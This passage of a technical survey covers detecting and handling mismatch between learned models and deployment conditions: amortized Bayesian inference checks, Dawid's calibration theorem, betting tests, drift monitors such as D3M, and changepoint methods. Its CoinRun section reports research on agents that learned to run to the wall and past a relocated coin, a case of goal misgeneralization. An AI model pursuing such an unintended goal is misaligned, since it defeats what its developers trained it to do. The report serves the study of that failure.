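
### Comparing the network with an exact sampler

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) methods, such as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, provide the reference answer for many scientific models. Kühmichel and colleagues point out that a converged MCMC run returns the posterior for the assumed model, even if that model describes reality poorly. A network's output on data unlike its training simulations, however, may not correspond to any coherent Bayesian update.

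The check is to run the network and MCMC on the same real data, with the same prior and model. If they disagree, the network's approximation has failed. If they agree but their forecasts don't match later outcomes, the prior or the simulator is wrong. Both problems can occur together, so this comparison should come first. Until the network has passed it, a bad forecast is only weak evidence against the scientific model.

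Mishra, Habermann and colleagues (2025) give an example where the exact answer is known in *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data*. A network had to infer ten unknown means, each with an N(0, 1) prior, from one observation of each with noise variance 1. If every observation is 2, the exact posterior for each mean is 1 ± 0.71, but the network's posterior had almost zero width. Such data are not very unusual, since about 3% of datasets from the training simulator lie at least as far from the centre.

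A cheaper check than a full MCMC run uses a rearrangement of Bayes' rule:

p(D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / p(θ | D)

The left-hand side doesn't depend on θ, so the right-hand side must be the same for every θ. A deployer can replace p(θ | D) with the network's output and check whether the ratio stays constant. If the network reported 1 ± 0.1 for one of the means above instead of 1 ± 0.71, the ratio would be seven times as large at 1.2 as at 1.

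Mishra and colleagues penalise variation in this ratio during training, using real data without needing to know its true parameters. In the example, this made the network's posterior almost exact, even for data well beyond anything used in training. The network is still trained to approximate the posterior for the assumed prior and model, so the method can correct a bad approximation but not a wrong prior. In the two-slope example, it would push the forecast towards 2.

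In *Amortized Bayesian Workflow*, Li, Vehtari and colleagues (2024) use the same ratio to decide which datasets need MCMC. They first flag datasets that look unusual compared with the training simulations. For those, they use the ratio to reweight the network's samples, or run MCMC if a few samples dominate the weights. For a model of decision-making applied to 15,000 people, 13,498 datasets passed the first test. Reweighting corrected 827 of the others, MCMC resolved 554, and 121 remained unresolved. The procedure took 11 hours, compared with an estimated eight days for MCMC on every dataset.

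In another of their tests, the data came from a prior twice as wide as the one used in training, and only 523 of 1,000 datasets passed the first check. Passing it doesn't guarantee an accurate posterior, and Li and colleagues suggest sending every dataset through the later steps when accuracy is critical. Reweighting can also miss a separate peak of the posterior if the network never draws samples from it.

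A poor training prior can also cause the approximation to fail. *Amortized Bayesian Mixture Models* (2025) compared a network's posteriors with those from MCMC on data from experimental participants. For some participants, the network's posterior was too far from the MCMC posterior to correct by reweighting. For one of these participants, the MCMC posterior for two parameters lay in the tails of the prior, where training simulations would have been rare.

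### The gap between simulator and reality

For many simulators, the likelihood can't be calculated, which rules out both ordinary MCMC and the ratio check. The remaining option is to check whether the real data resemble the simulations. In *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks*, Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues (2024) do this check inside the network. The first part of the network compresses each dataset into a short list of summary numbers, and they train it so that the summaries of simulated datasets follow a standard Gaussian distribution. They then measure how far the summaries of real data depart from those of the simulations.

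To see whether this distance predicts errors in the posterior, they used a reaction-time model that could also be fitted with MCMC. They replaced 10% of the simulated reaction times with fast guesses, slow responses or both. The table gives two distances for each case, and lower values mean closer agreement.

| Reaction times | Network's posterior from MCMC posterior | Summaries from those of training simulations |
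|---|---|---|
| Uncontaminated | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Slow responses | 0.55 | 1.18 |
| Fast and slow | 1.90 | 2.33 |
| Fast guesses | 2.66 | 2.68 |

The two measures put the cases in the same order, so unusual summaries were a useful warning. But the MCMC posterior didn't describe the participants reliably either, because the assumed model didn't allow for guesses or lapses of attention. Replacing the network with MCMC would therefore have fixed only the approximation error. Adding guesses and lapses to the simulator and retraining the network would address both problems.

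The summaries can also hide a gap between the training and deployment data. In a simpler experiment, the network had to infer two means from 100 observations. With two summary numbers, the test detected a wrong prior but not a wrong noise level. The exact posterior for the assumed model depends only on the sample means, so the network could discard the spread of the data and still compute that posterior fairly accurately. If the real noise were larger than assumed, the intervals would be too narrow, as in any model that underestimates the noise, and the test would give no warning. With four summary numbers, the test detected the wrong noise level, but the network's posterior was less accurate on such data.

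Passing the test is weak evidence when there are few real datasets. Schmitt and colleagues applied their test to Germany's COVID-19 figures for March and April 2020, found nothing unusual, and concluded that the epidemic model was well specified for that period. But they also estimated that a test with a single time series would miss about 37% of series from a model that lacks the compartment for carriers of the disease.

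### Tables whose rules change over time

Standard prior-fitted networks train on synthetic tables in which the same process generates the labelled rows and the rows to predict. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, warn that these networks can therefore lose accuracy without any sign of it when deployment data drift. Exact inference with a correct model could tolerate a change in the inputs alone, but a network trained this way has trained on few tables in which the new rows differ from the labelled ones.

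One response is to include drift in the training prior. *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (Helli, Schnurr and colleagues, 2024) generates each synthetic table from a structural causal model, in which each variable depends on certain others plus noise. A second causal model changes the strength of those dependencies over time, and each row has a time label. The trained network can then use past rows to estimate how the dependencies are changing and project the change forward. On 18 datasets with changes over time, eight of them synthetic, the network's accuracy on later periods was 0.744, compared with 0.688 for the strongest baselines.

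This prior did not protect against every shift. Nguyen and colleagues tested the network on 14 datasets with other kinds of shift, many of them not gradual changes over time. Every shift that had harmed the standard network also harmed this one, and results on three datasets built from images became measurably worse. A prior that allows for one kind of change can make predictions worse when a different kind occurs. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) still describes the robustness of such networks to shift as underexplored.

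Nguyen and colleagues also propose an alarm that doesn't need outcomes from the new site. It briefly retrains the final part of the network to contradict the network's earlier predictions on rows from the new site while staying accurate on labelled rows from the original site. If this is unusually easy, the alarm goes off. The alarm performed well in their tests, but the proof that it works covers only extreme shifts, and the proof's main condition failed on all ten benchmarks where they estimated it.

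### Telling a network a prior that excludes the truth

Some networks accept a prior from the user at deployment. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design with In-Context Knowledge Conditioning*, trained one that chooses a series of measurements and updates its posterior after each. In one task, it had to locate two hidden sources in a square using 20 noisy measurements. The prior for each coordinate was a histogram, and Zhao and colleagues tried two kinds that gave zero probability to the interval containing the coordinate's true value. The scores below are lower bounds on the information gained about the sources, so higher is better.

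| Supplied prior | After 5 measurements | After 20 measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated near the truth | 5.77 | 13.03 |
| Uniform | 4.25 | 12.83 |
| Miscalibrated, as in training | 3.90 | 12.61 |
| Zero at the truth, concentrated elsewhere | 3.89 | 12.56 |
| Zero at the truth, concentrated at the edges | 4.27 | 12.77 |

A Bayesian learner that took these histograms literally would assign zero probability to the truth, however many measurements it made. The network did nearly as well with them as with a uniform prior, so it wasn't taking them literally. Its training had included misleading histograms, which taught it to treat a supplied prior as evidence that could be wrong. A separate component for filtering out unreliable information made little difference in this task. Training with a larger share of accurate histograms improved results when the supplied prior was good but worsened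 them when it was miscalibrated.

Zhao and colleagues also tested misleading data from earlier experiments and earlier data with a different kind of noise, and again performance did not drop sharply. They caution that these three shifts "do not establish robustness to arbitrary deployment mismatch". The sources always lay inside the square used in training, so the training distribution included the truth although the user's prior excluded it. In the two-slope example, this is like telling the network that the slope is −1 when it is really +1. They did not test sources outside the square, which would correspond to a slope such as 0.5.

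## Detecting the mismatch

Checks before deployment compare a learner with simulations, held-out data or an exact calculation. After deployment, someone also has to notice when conditions no longer resemble anything the learner's hypotheses describe. The learner's own probabilities are little help here, because a Bayesian forecaster that gets regular feedback assigns probability 1, in advance, to its forecasts proving calibrated. A monitor therefore needs something the model lacks, such as a rival hypothesis or outcomes the model never receives.

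### A forecaster certain of its own calibration

Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), considers a forecaster who gives a probability of rain each day and learns the outcome before making the next forecast. Let f_i be the forecast for day i, and let y_i be 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. An auditor selects some of the days and compares forecasts with outcomes on those days alone. The auditor may fix the list in advance or decide day by day, using anything the forecaster knows at the time but not the outcome itself. Dawid proved that if the auditor keeps selecting days forever,

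P( the average of y_i − f_i over the selected days → 0 ) = 1

An auditor could select Mondays, days after rain, or days with a forecast near 30%. In each case, the forecaster is certain that the share of rainy days will match the average forecast on the selected days in the long run. As in Doob's theorem, this certainty is under the forecaster's own prior.

The proof uses the fact that each error y_i − f_i has an expected value of zero under P, whatever happened before, because f_i is the forecaster's probability given everything known so far. The errors are therefore uncorrelated under P, and each has a variance of at most 1/4. Their average over n selected days then has a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√n), which is 0.05 after 100 days and 0.005 after 10,000. The argument fails if the selection depends on the outcomes being forecast, for example if an auditor picks only dry days.

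Dawid illustrates the consequence with temperatures. Each day the forecaster states a median for tomorrow's maximum, a value it considers the temperature equally likely to exceed or fall below. Suppose 80 of the last 100 temperatures exceeded their medians. By the forecaster's own probabilities, the chance of at least 80 was less than one in a billion. The forecaster can raise tomorrow's median if some of its hypotheses allow for warmer weather. But it must still give the temperature a probability of one half of exceeding whatever median it states, so it can never conclude that its medians tend to be too low. For the same reason, it can't recalibrate. If rain followed only 20% of its past 30% forecasts, the forecaster can't change its next 30% to 20%, because it already used that record to arrive at the 30%.

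The theorem depends on feedback, which many deployed models don't get. In the coin example, every training flip started heads-up, and the learner gives even odds to hypothesis A (a 0.7 chance of heads from tails-up) and hypothesis B (0.3). Without seeing the outcomes, it forecasts a 0.5 chance of heads for each of the next 100 tails-up flips, even though it is certain that the long-run share of heads will be either 0.7 or 0.3. A frozen Bayesian model can therefore predict that its forecasts will be miscalibrated, but not in which direction.

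### Widening the model or testing it from outside

Dawid sees his theorem as a problem for the view that rational opinions only have to be coherent, meaning that they obey the rules of probability. The theorem implies that a coherent forecaster who gets feedback must give lasting miscalibration probability zero. But Dawid accepts a version of Cromwell's rule, which forbids giving probability zero to any event that people can't reasonably ignore. Miscalibration is such an event, since real forecasters are rarely well calibrated.

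Joseph Kadane, in a comment published with Dawid's paper, thinks the result is less troubling. He argues that coherence is a weak requirement. Someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and no even-numbered day is coherent, and will soon be wrong. The theorem also assumes a prior that covers every future observation that might affect a forecast, including new meteorological theories. Nobody could write such a prior down. Anyone who could would already have decided how to respond to every possible record of errors. Kadane does not find it unreasonable for that person to expect to learn all there is to know about tomorrow's rain.

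On this view, failed forecasts suggest that the hypothesis class was too narrow, and the remedy is to widen it. If temperatures keep exceeding their forecast medians, the forecaster may need a hypothesis that includes a warming trend, or a changepoint model that allows the process to change at an unknown time. But Dawid's theorem applies to the wider learner too, which will still assign probability one to its own calibration and can't detect whatever its hypotheses still leave out. Someone must also think of the extra hypothesis beforehand. Bayes' rule can't raise a probability from zero, so adding a hypothesis after a failure is not a Bayesian update. Dawid considers whether a forecaster could take its own calibration record into account and remain coherent. He doubts it, because an auditor can select days in so many ways, but he doesn't rule it out.

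The other reply keeps the model and tests it from outside. George Box proposed in 1980 that scientists should use Bayes' rule to learn within a model, but separately compare the data with the model's predictions and replace the model if they conflict. Dawid similarly points out that people already use a statistical system for medical diagnosis while it seems to work, and change or discard it when its predictions clearly conflict with reality. He thinks forecasters should be as tentative about their own probabilities. Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi argued in 2013 that checking and revising models is central to good Bayesian statistics, even though it falls outside Bayesian updating.

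Anyone who tests a model from outside concedes that Bayes' rule is not a complete account of learning. The prior doesn't determine which tests to run, or how bad a result must be before someone drops the model. Dawid finds no clear logical principles for making these choices, and he acknowledges that the revised forecasts might be no better calibrated than coherent ones.

Changes that someone can foresee belong in the hypothesis class, where the learner can respond to them automatically, and the deployer can use tests outside the learner to check for some of the others.

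### Betting against the model

Dawid's example of a model that needs such a test is the coin learner with a uniform prior. If the data come from a two-state chain that repeats its last value 90% of the time, half the values are heads in the long run, so the forecasts approach 0.5 and look calibrated overall. But an auditor who selects only the steps that follow heads finds heads again on 90% of them.

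A predictive check compares the real data with simulations from the fitted model. It can reveal that a model that assumes independent steps has been fitted to a chain that tends to repeat its last value, but only if the tester thinks of counting the switches between 0 and 1. In 100 steps with about as many 1s as 0s, the model predicts about 50 switches, with a standard deviation of 5, while the chain typically produces about 10. Comparing the number of 1s wouldn't reveal the mismatch, because the model has fitted that number.

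A betting test expresses the same suspicion as a rival forecast. A bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets only on steps that follow a 1, giving another 1 a probability of 0.9. The model offers odds that are fair by its own forecast of 0.5. Each bet multiplies the bettor's wealth by the ratio of the two probabilities for what actually happens:

0.9/0.5 = 1.8 if another 1 follows

0.1/0.5 = 0.2 if a 0 follows

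If the model is right, the average multiplier is 0.5 × 1.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 1, so the bettor can't expect to gain. If the chain is the true process, the logarithm of the bettor's wealth grows on average by

0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2 = 0.37 nats per bet

Since ln 20 is about 3.0, the bettor reaches a wealth of 20 after about eight bets.

If the model is right, an alarm set to go off when the bettor's wealth reaches 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever going off. To see why, suppose the bettor stops on reaching 20, and let a be the probability of getting there. Every bet is fair, so expected wealth stays at 1 however long the betting continues. The cases that reach 20 contribute at least 20a to that expectation, and wealth is never negative, so 20a can't exceed 1. This is Ville's inequality. If the learner is still uncertain about the coin's bias, the 5% is an average over its prior, and the false-alarm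 rate may be higher for a bias that is unlikely under the prior.

The limit holds however often someone checks the bettor's wealth. By contrast, a hospital that ran an ordinary test with a 5% false-alarm rate on a fresh batch of patients each week would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm in 20 weeks. The running product described earlier for confirming a label-shift correction is also a betting test, in which the corrected forecast sets the bets.

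The bettor's wealth is also a Bayes factor, the ratio of the probabilities that two hypotheses give to the same data:

wealth = p(outcomes | rival) / p(outcomes | model)

If the learner had given the chain a prior weight of 1%, it would have multiplied its prior odds of 1 to 99 by this ratio. It would give the chain a probability of 17% at a wealth of 20, and would reach even odds after about a dozen bets. An alarm at 20 therefore doesn't mean that the model is 95% likely to be wrong. A learner that gave the chain no weight can't use the ratio, so somebody else has to compute it.

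The test's speed depends on the rival's forecast. A bettor who uses 0.6 instead of 0.9 still profits but needs about 21 bets to multiply the stake by 20. A bettor who expects the values to alternate, and so uses 0.1, loses 1.4 nats per bet. A tester who is unsure can divide the initial stake equally among ten bettors with different forecasts. Their combined bet is still fair under the model, so the 5% limit still applies. If one of them uses 0.9, that bettor must multiply its share by 200, which takes about 14 bets.

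The probabilities that such bets require are hard to write down for images or text. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Classifier-Based Nonparametric Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, train a classifier on stored examples from the original conditions and one or more alternatives, then bet on the labels it gives new inputs. In a simplified version, the classifier labels each scan as coming from the old scanner or one of several newer ones. The bettor stakes a third of its wealth on the most common new label so far against the old one. If the scanner hasn't changed and the classifier gives the old label more often than any other, these bets lose money on average and the false-alarm limit holds. If 60% of scans from a new scanner get the right label and 30% get the old one, the bettor's wealth reaches 20 after about 59 scans.

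This test needs no outcomes, but it does need examples of each alternative in advance. Hsu and Shekhar show that it can tolerate some mismatch between the stored examples and the new data, provided the classifier separates the conditions well enough. An alarm means the inputs have changed, which may or may not have made the forecasts worse.

### Scoring how unusual the inputs are

If no examples of the new conditions exist, a monitor can fit a distribution to the training inputs and flag new inputs with low density under it. The 2025 review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* notes that the generative models it covers need no labelled data for this. Some monitors use an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct ordinary inputs, and flag any input it reconstructs badly. Others measure the Mahalanobis distance, the distance from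 the average training input adjusted for how much each feature varies and how the features are correlated.

Low density is an unreliable sign of an unusual input when there are many features. If an input has 100 independent Gaussian features, each scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its squared distance from the centre is typically about 100, so its density is lower than the density at the centre by a factor of about e^50. If a hospital's data feed fails and the software replaces all 100 readings with their training averages, the resulting input lies exactly at the centre. A monitor that flags low density will pass this input because it has the highest possible density, although it looks nothing like a real patient's data.

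Density scores also don't reflect what the model does with an input. For example, a classifier with a well-placed threshold can be right far from its training data, and a density-based monitor would then raise a false alarm. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which studies models that control robots from images and instructions, adds that density-based detectors tend to memorise the training tasks. Detectors can instead be trained on labelled examples of unusual inputs, but these transfer poorly from one kind of disturbance to another.

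### Searching for a plausible model that disagrees

Disagreement among hypotheses is useful to a deployer because it shows where the training data don't settle the answer. But an approximate posterior may include only hypotheses that make the same mistake. One response is to search for a plausible model that disagrees with them as much as possible.

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, do this with a method called D3M, short for Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring. It has three stages:

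1. Train a network whose last layer gives a Gaussian distribution over the scores for each class. The average over this distribution supplies the model's ordinary predictions.
2. Draw a batch of held-out inputs from the original site, sample many alternative sets of predictions for it, and record the highest share of the batch on which any set disagrees with the ordinary predictions. Repeat with many batches to learn how high this maximum usually is.
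3. Calculate the same maximum for a batch of new inputs, and raise an alarm if it is higher than, say, 90% of the recorded values.

The monitor requires no outcomes, and once running it no longer needs the training data, which helps where privacy rules restrict storage. If nothing has changed, each check has about a 10% chance of a false alarm. Unlike the betting test's limit, this one applies to each check separately, so ten independent checks have about a 65% chance of at least one false alarm.

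Because only the last layer varies, the sampled predictions would mostly agree. Nguyen and colleagues therefore flatten the class probabilities and draw each predicted label at random from them. This increases the disagreement, but some of it now comes from the random draws rather than from competing hypotheses. If every sampled model gave the leading class a probability of 0.7, the random labels would still disagree with the ordinary prediction 30% of the time. So the alarm responds to low confidence as well as to epistemic uncertainty.

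The method was tested on three shifts known to reduce accuracy. Two were shifts between hospitals, one in heart-disease records and the other in tissue slides. The third used CIFAR-10.1, a set of new photographs collected to resemble the CIFAR-10 images. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each method raised an alarm, with batches of 10 or 50 inputs and a nominal false-alarm rate of 10%.

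| Method | Heart disease, 10 | Heart disease, 50 | CIFAR-10.1, 10 | CIFAR-10.1, 50 | Tissue slides, 10 | Tissue slides, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 11 | 66 | 5 | 4 | 16 | 89 |
| Classifier that separates old inputs from new | 15 | 98 | 3 | 4 | 11 | 59 |
| Deep ensemble | 13 | 64 | 33 | 68 | 14 | 82 |
| Detectron | 24 | 82 | 37 | 83 | 97 | 96 |
| D3M | 38 | 69 | 40 | 74 | 89 | 99 |

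The two methods that look only at how the inputs differ failed on CIFAR-10.1, raising alarms less often than the nominal false-alarm rate. The new photographs look much like the old ones, but the model makes more mistakes on them, which the methods based on disagreement often detected. On the heart-disease records, however, the classifier caught nearly every shift with 50 patients, while D3M caught 69%. Detectron, which retrains models to disagree on the new inputs, was more reliable than D3M in several comparisons, but it needs the training data and fresh computation for each check, much like the alarm for prior-fitted networks.

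Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether D3M avoids raising alarms over harmless changes. They trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days, then ran it on records from later half-year periods. Its performance hardly fell, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained the model only on patients aged 18 to 52 and added older patients to the test data, performance fell clearly and all the methods they compared detected the shift.

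D3M's detection rates varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points when tested with 50 heart-disease patients. The method also needs careful tuning, because flattening the probabilities too much can produce an alarm on every batch, including batches from the original site. A deployer should measure the false-alarm rate on original-site data not used for tuning.

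D3M is formally guaranteed to detect harmful shifts and avoid flagging harmless ones under certain assumptions about the shift and the true labels. Any method that works without observed outcomes needs assumptions of this kind.

### Agents that ran past the coin

Disagreement can fail even when the new inputs contain the relevant change. CoinRun is a video game in which an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin is always at the right end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the right wall" fit the training data equally well. When researchers move the coin, the trained agent runs past it to the wall.

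Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* summarises a 2026 study by Pavel Czempin and colleagues, then under submission, in which such an agent could hand control to a mentor that knew where to go. The researchers compared several signals for when to ask. Ensemble disagreement did no better than asking at random at the start of a level, and neither did Deep SVDD, a method that flags inputs whose internal representations lie far from those of ordinary inputs.

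The study measured how much reward the agent earned for a given amount of help. It shows that disagreement was no better than chance at choosing when to ask, but not how accurately each signal detected the moved coin. The two best methods were asking at random on each time step and asking when the agent's most probable action had a low probability. Plaut suggests that a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler change than those that detection methods usually have to detect.

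An earlier version, *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), tested five measures of the agent's uncertainty about its next action on 1,000 levels. All five did worse than asking for help at random time steps, and Deep SVDD did about as well as random asking. The agent was rarely uncertain when it met the coin. It mostly asked for help after reaching the right-hand wall and finding nothing there, whereas random requests often came early enough to be useful.

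Trinh and colleagues tested whether the necessary information was available by training two controllers on the test levels to decide when the mentor should take over. The controller that received the game's images called the mentor on 11.4% of time steps when the coin was present and on none when it was absent. The controller that received only the agent's internal features called the mentor on 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without it, and tended to do so near ledges. Trinh and colleagues concluded that the agent's features did not represent the coin at all.

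When a Bayesian method samples only the last layer of a network, all the sampled models use the same features, so their predictions can't differ because of something those features leave out. An ensemble of separately trained networks can avoid this limitation, but if the coin's position never affected the reward in training, every member may learn to ignore it.

No other signal has proved reliable across tasks either. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods for deciding when to call an expert, using 19 environments. No method was consistently best, and all fell well short of the best possible policy. Deployers therefore have to test a signal on the kinds of changes they expect, including those that are small in the image but important to the task.

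### Changes that leave no trace in the inputs

A monitor that works without outcomes cannot detect conditional shift, a change in p(y | x), if p(x) stays the same. It calculates its alarm from the inputs alone, because the model's predictions and any disagreement among sampled models are also functions of the inputs. The alarm therefore has exactly the same probability after the change as before. A monitor with a 10% false-alarm rate will still go off 10% of the time, however large the change and however many inputs it processes.

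At the hospital where doctors intervene earlier, fewer patients may deteriorate even though their readings have the same distribution as before. No analysis of the readings alone would detect this change. Many real conditional shifts also change the inputs, so a monitor may catch them indirectly, but a deployer can't count on that.

In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the difference between label shift and conditional shift in selective prediction. They trained five models to identify what users were asking a digital assistant to do, on a dataset that includes requests outside the assistant's scope. Coverage is the share of cases the system answers itself, and precision is the share of those answers that are correct. The confidence threshold was set by a statistical test on labelled examples, with a default precision target of 0.90.

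For label shift, they raised the share of out-of-scope requests from 6.25% to 30%. The table gives the results with the old threshold and with two corrections.

| Policy | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Old threshold | 0.753 | – |
| Correction with the true frequencies | 0.935 | 0.455 |
| Correction with estimated frequencies | 0.867 | 0.687 |

Using the true frequencies restored the system's precision, but it then answered fewer than half of the requests. It answered more with the estimated frequencies, but its precision was below the target.

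To test conditional shift, Priye and colleagues left the inputs unchanged and turned some of the models' confident, correct answers into errors. Reweighting had no effect, because the ratio of new to old input densities was 1 everywhere. When they changed 5% of these answers, setting a new threshold with fresh labels restored precision to 0.913, at a coverage of 0.517. When they changed 10%, no threshold passed the test and the system stopped answering.

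In one experiment, a monitor obtained labels for 5% of the traffic and tested two signals at 40 checkpoints. It caught a conditional shift of 2.5% within 2,000 probes in only 11.3% of cases, so the system would usually have kept making the extra errors throughout that period.

### Where to spend the labels

Small changes in an error rate are hard to detect even with a test designed for them. Suppose errors rise from 5% to 7.5%. A bettor who knew both rates would gain on average

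0.075 ln(0.075/0.05) + 0.925 ln(0.925/0.95) = 0.0057 nats per labelled case

and would need about 520 labelled cases to reach 20. If the deployer labels one case in 20, the system handles about 10,400 cases in that time and makes about 260 extra errors.

Choosing which cases to label can help far more than improving the test. Suppose the whole rise in errors comes from a tenth of the cases, such as patients from one ward, where the error rate goes from 5% to 30%. A bettor then gains 0.32 nats per labelled case from that ward and reaches 20 after about nine of them. If the deployer uses the entire labelling budget on that ward, the alarm typically comes after about 185 cases instead of 10,400. The test remains valid as long as the deployer, like Dawid's auditor, chooses cases using only what is known before the outcome.

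Usually nobody knows which group will change, so the deployer can divide the stake among ten bettors, one for each group, and spread the labels evenly. The share bet on the affected ward must then grow 200-fold, which takes about 16 labelled cases from that ward, or about 3,300 cases overall. That is still about a third of the number needed to test the overall error rate alone. Choosing the worst group by its errors and then testing it on the same errors would remove the limit on false alarms.

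Certifying that a system is still safe can require even more labels than detecting a change. Priye and colleagues calculate how many answered cases a deployer must label to have an 80% chance of certifying a precision of at least 0.90, while keeping the probability of any false certificate below 5%. If the true error rate is 5%, certifying one group takes 179 labelled cases, and certifying 50 groups separately takes 450 in each. If the true error rate is 9%, just under the 10% limit, each of the 50 groups requires 13,407.

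These counts don't include the time spent waiting for outcomes. The Veterans Health Administration's score predicts death or hospitalization within 90 days, so nobody can confirm that a patient avoided both until the 90 days end. A deployer can shorten the wait by also forecasting something that resolves sooner, such as hospitalization within a week, and betting against those forecasts. The early test is useful to the extent that the same changes would affect both outcomes.

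## Tracking conditions that keep changing

An alarm can show that conditions have changed, but someone still has to decide what to do with the data from before the change. A learner whose hypotheses allow for change can make that decision through ordinary updating.

Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time for 1,000 flips, and 10% of the time after that. A learner with a uniform prior over a fixed chance of heads forecasts a 90% chance of heads at the switch. After 50 more flips, 5 of them heads, it still forecasts 86%, because it has seen 905 heads in 1,050 flips. A learner that cuts the weight of its old data by 5% at every flip forecasts about 16% at that point. Over those 50 flips, the first learner's total log loss is about 80 nats higher than that of someone who knows the true chance, and the second learner's is about 16 nats higher.

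As with the swapped coin earlier, none of the first learner's hypotheses allows for a change.

### Inferring when the last change happened

A Bayesian learner can handle this by adding hypotheses about when the coin changed. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) does this using the run length, the number of observations since the last change. The learner keeps a probability for every possible run length r, along with the counts of heads and tails in the last r flips. It also needs a hazard rate H, the probability that the coin changes at any given step. If H is 1/200, the coin changes once every 200 flips on average.

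When a new outcome y arrives, the learner does the following:

1. For each run length, it calculates the probability p(y | r) of the outcome, using only the data since that run began.
2. It multiplies the run length's old probability by p(y | r) and by 1 − H. The result is the weight for a run that continues and is now one step longer.
3. It multiplies the same old probability by p(y | r) and by H, and adds up the results over all run lengths. The total is the weight for run length zero, where the next flip starts a new regime from the original prior.
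4. It divides all the weights by their sum, then forecasts the next flip by averaging the forecasts of all the run lengths.

Suppose the hazard is 1/200 and the learner is nearly certain that it is in a long run with 90% heads. Three tails now arrive in a row. Without a change, their probability is 0.1³, or 1/1000. If a new regime began just before the first tail, the uniform prior gives them a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4. The odds of that change against no change are

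(1/200) × (1/4) / (1/1000) = 1.25

Five tails in a row raise the odds to about 83 to 1. Including changes that might have happened after the first tail raises the two figures to about 1.4 and 95. After the fifth tail, this learner gives heads a probability of about 0.15, while the learner that discounts by 5% still gives them 0.70.

The unchanged coin also produces three tails in a row about once in 1,100 flips. The learner then briefly favours a change that has not happened. But it still keeps the long run as a possibility, so a few heads are enough to restore the old forecast.

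Adams and MacKay applied the method to 4,050 readings taken while drilling a well, with an expected regime length of 250 readings. Drops in the inferred run length closely matched the jumps in the readings, and the forecasts widened just after each jump, when the learner had little relevant data.

Exact updating gets slower over time because each observation adds another possible run length. Adams and MacKay suggest dropping run lengths whose combined probability is below a threshold such as 1 in 10,000. In *Bagel*, Yang, Fearnhead and Grose (2026) study the simpler problem of whether a single change has happened yet, and merge neighbouring change times instead of dropping any. They give priority to merging times that imply similar conditions after the change, because later data will affect those hypotheses in similar ways. They report that merging approximates the posterior over change times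 more accurately than dropping does.

Yang and colleagues also point out that if an early change would probably have set off an alarm by now, then monitoring that has continued without an alarm is evidence against such a change. They therefore suggest holding the prior probability of a past change constant over time and setting the alarm threshold using data that contain no change.

### Letting old data fade

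A learner that discounts old data doesn't need to infer when the change happened. With a discount factor λ, it raises the likelihood of an observation that is n steps old to the power λ^n. The weights add up to 1/(1 − λ), so a factor of 0.95 gives a memory of about 20 flips. Discounting makes the learner's beliefs depend mostly on recent data, whereas tempering every likelihood with the same fixed power slows the learner down without changing where it settles.

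A short memory makes forecasts noisy. If the coin stays at 90% heads, the discounted forecast has a standard deviation of about 0.05 however long the learner runs, which adds about 0.015 nats of loss per flip. A longer memory reduces this noise but makes the forecast slower to follow changes. If the chance of heads drifts by 0.001 per flip, the forecast lags by about 0.02 with a memory of 20 flips and by about 0.1 with a memory of 100 flips.

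The Kalman filter reaches much the same result from an explicit model of drift. It assumes that the quantity it tracks takes a small random step between observations, so it adds some variance to the posterior each time. If the steps are about a twentieth the size of the measurement noise, the filter eventually weights past data exactly as a 5% discount does. Choosing a 5% discount therefore implicitly assumes a particular rate of drift.

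That speed is hard to know. *FraudFox* (2026), which describes a system for detecting fraudulent orders, argues that the added variance is difficult to estimate and to summarise in one number, so it instead weights each update by the time since the order was placed. *Forgetting While Remembering, an Invariant Online Data-Driven Predictive Control Formulation* (2026) adjusts the speed after every observation, in whichever direction would have made that observation more probable. Because single observations are noisy, the method averages these adjustments over time, using a separate forgetting factor that somebody has to set.

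Discounting can also have little effect. *Adaptive Benign Overfitting (ABO)* (2026) compared λ = 0.9 with no discounting in models that had far more parameters than observations, and the errors were nearly identical. A model that can fit all its data exactly can fit new observations without fitting old ones less closely, so changing their weights hardly changes the fit.

### Switching between forecasters, and what it costs

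Old conditions sometimes return, as when a hospital goes in and out of flu season. A learner that starts again from its prior after each change has to relearn them every time. Fixed share, which Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth introduced in the 1990s, keeps a fixed set of k forecasters and switches between them. After each outcome, it updates their weights by Bayes' rule and then redistributes a small share α of the total equally:

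new weight = (1 − α) × updated weight + α/k

No forecaster's weight can fall below α/k, so one that has been wrong for years can recover within a few observations.

Koolen and de Rooij (2013), in *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies*, explain that this is exact Bayesian inference with a prior over sequences of forecasters. The ln(1/w) bound on total loss therefore applies again, with w now the prior probability of a whole sequence. Compared with the best sequence that makes s switches in t steps, fixed share loses at most

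(s + 1) ln k + s ln(1/α) + (t − 1 − s) ln(1/(1 − α))

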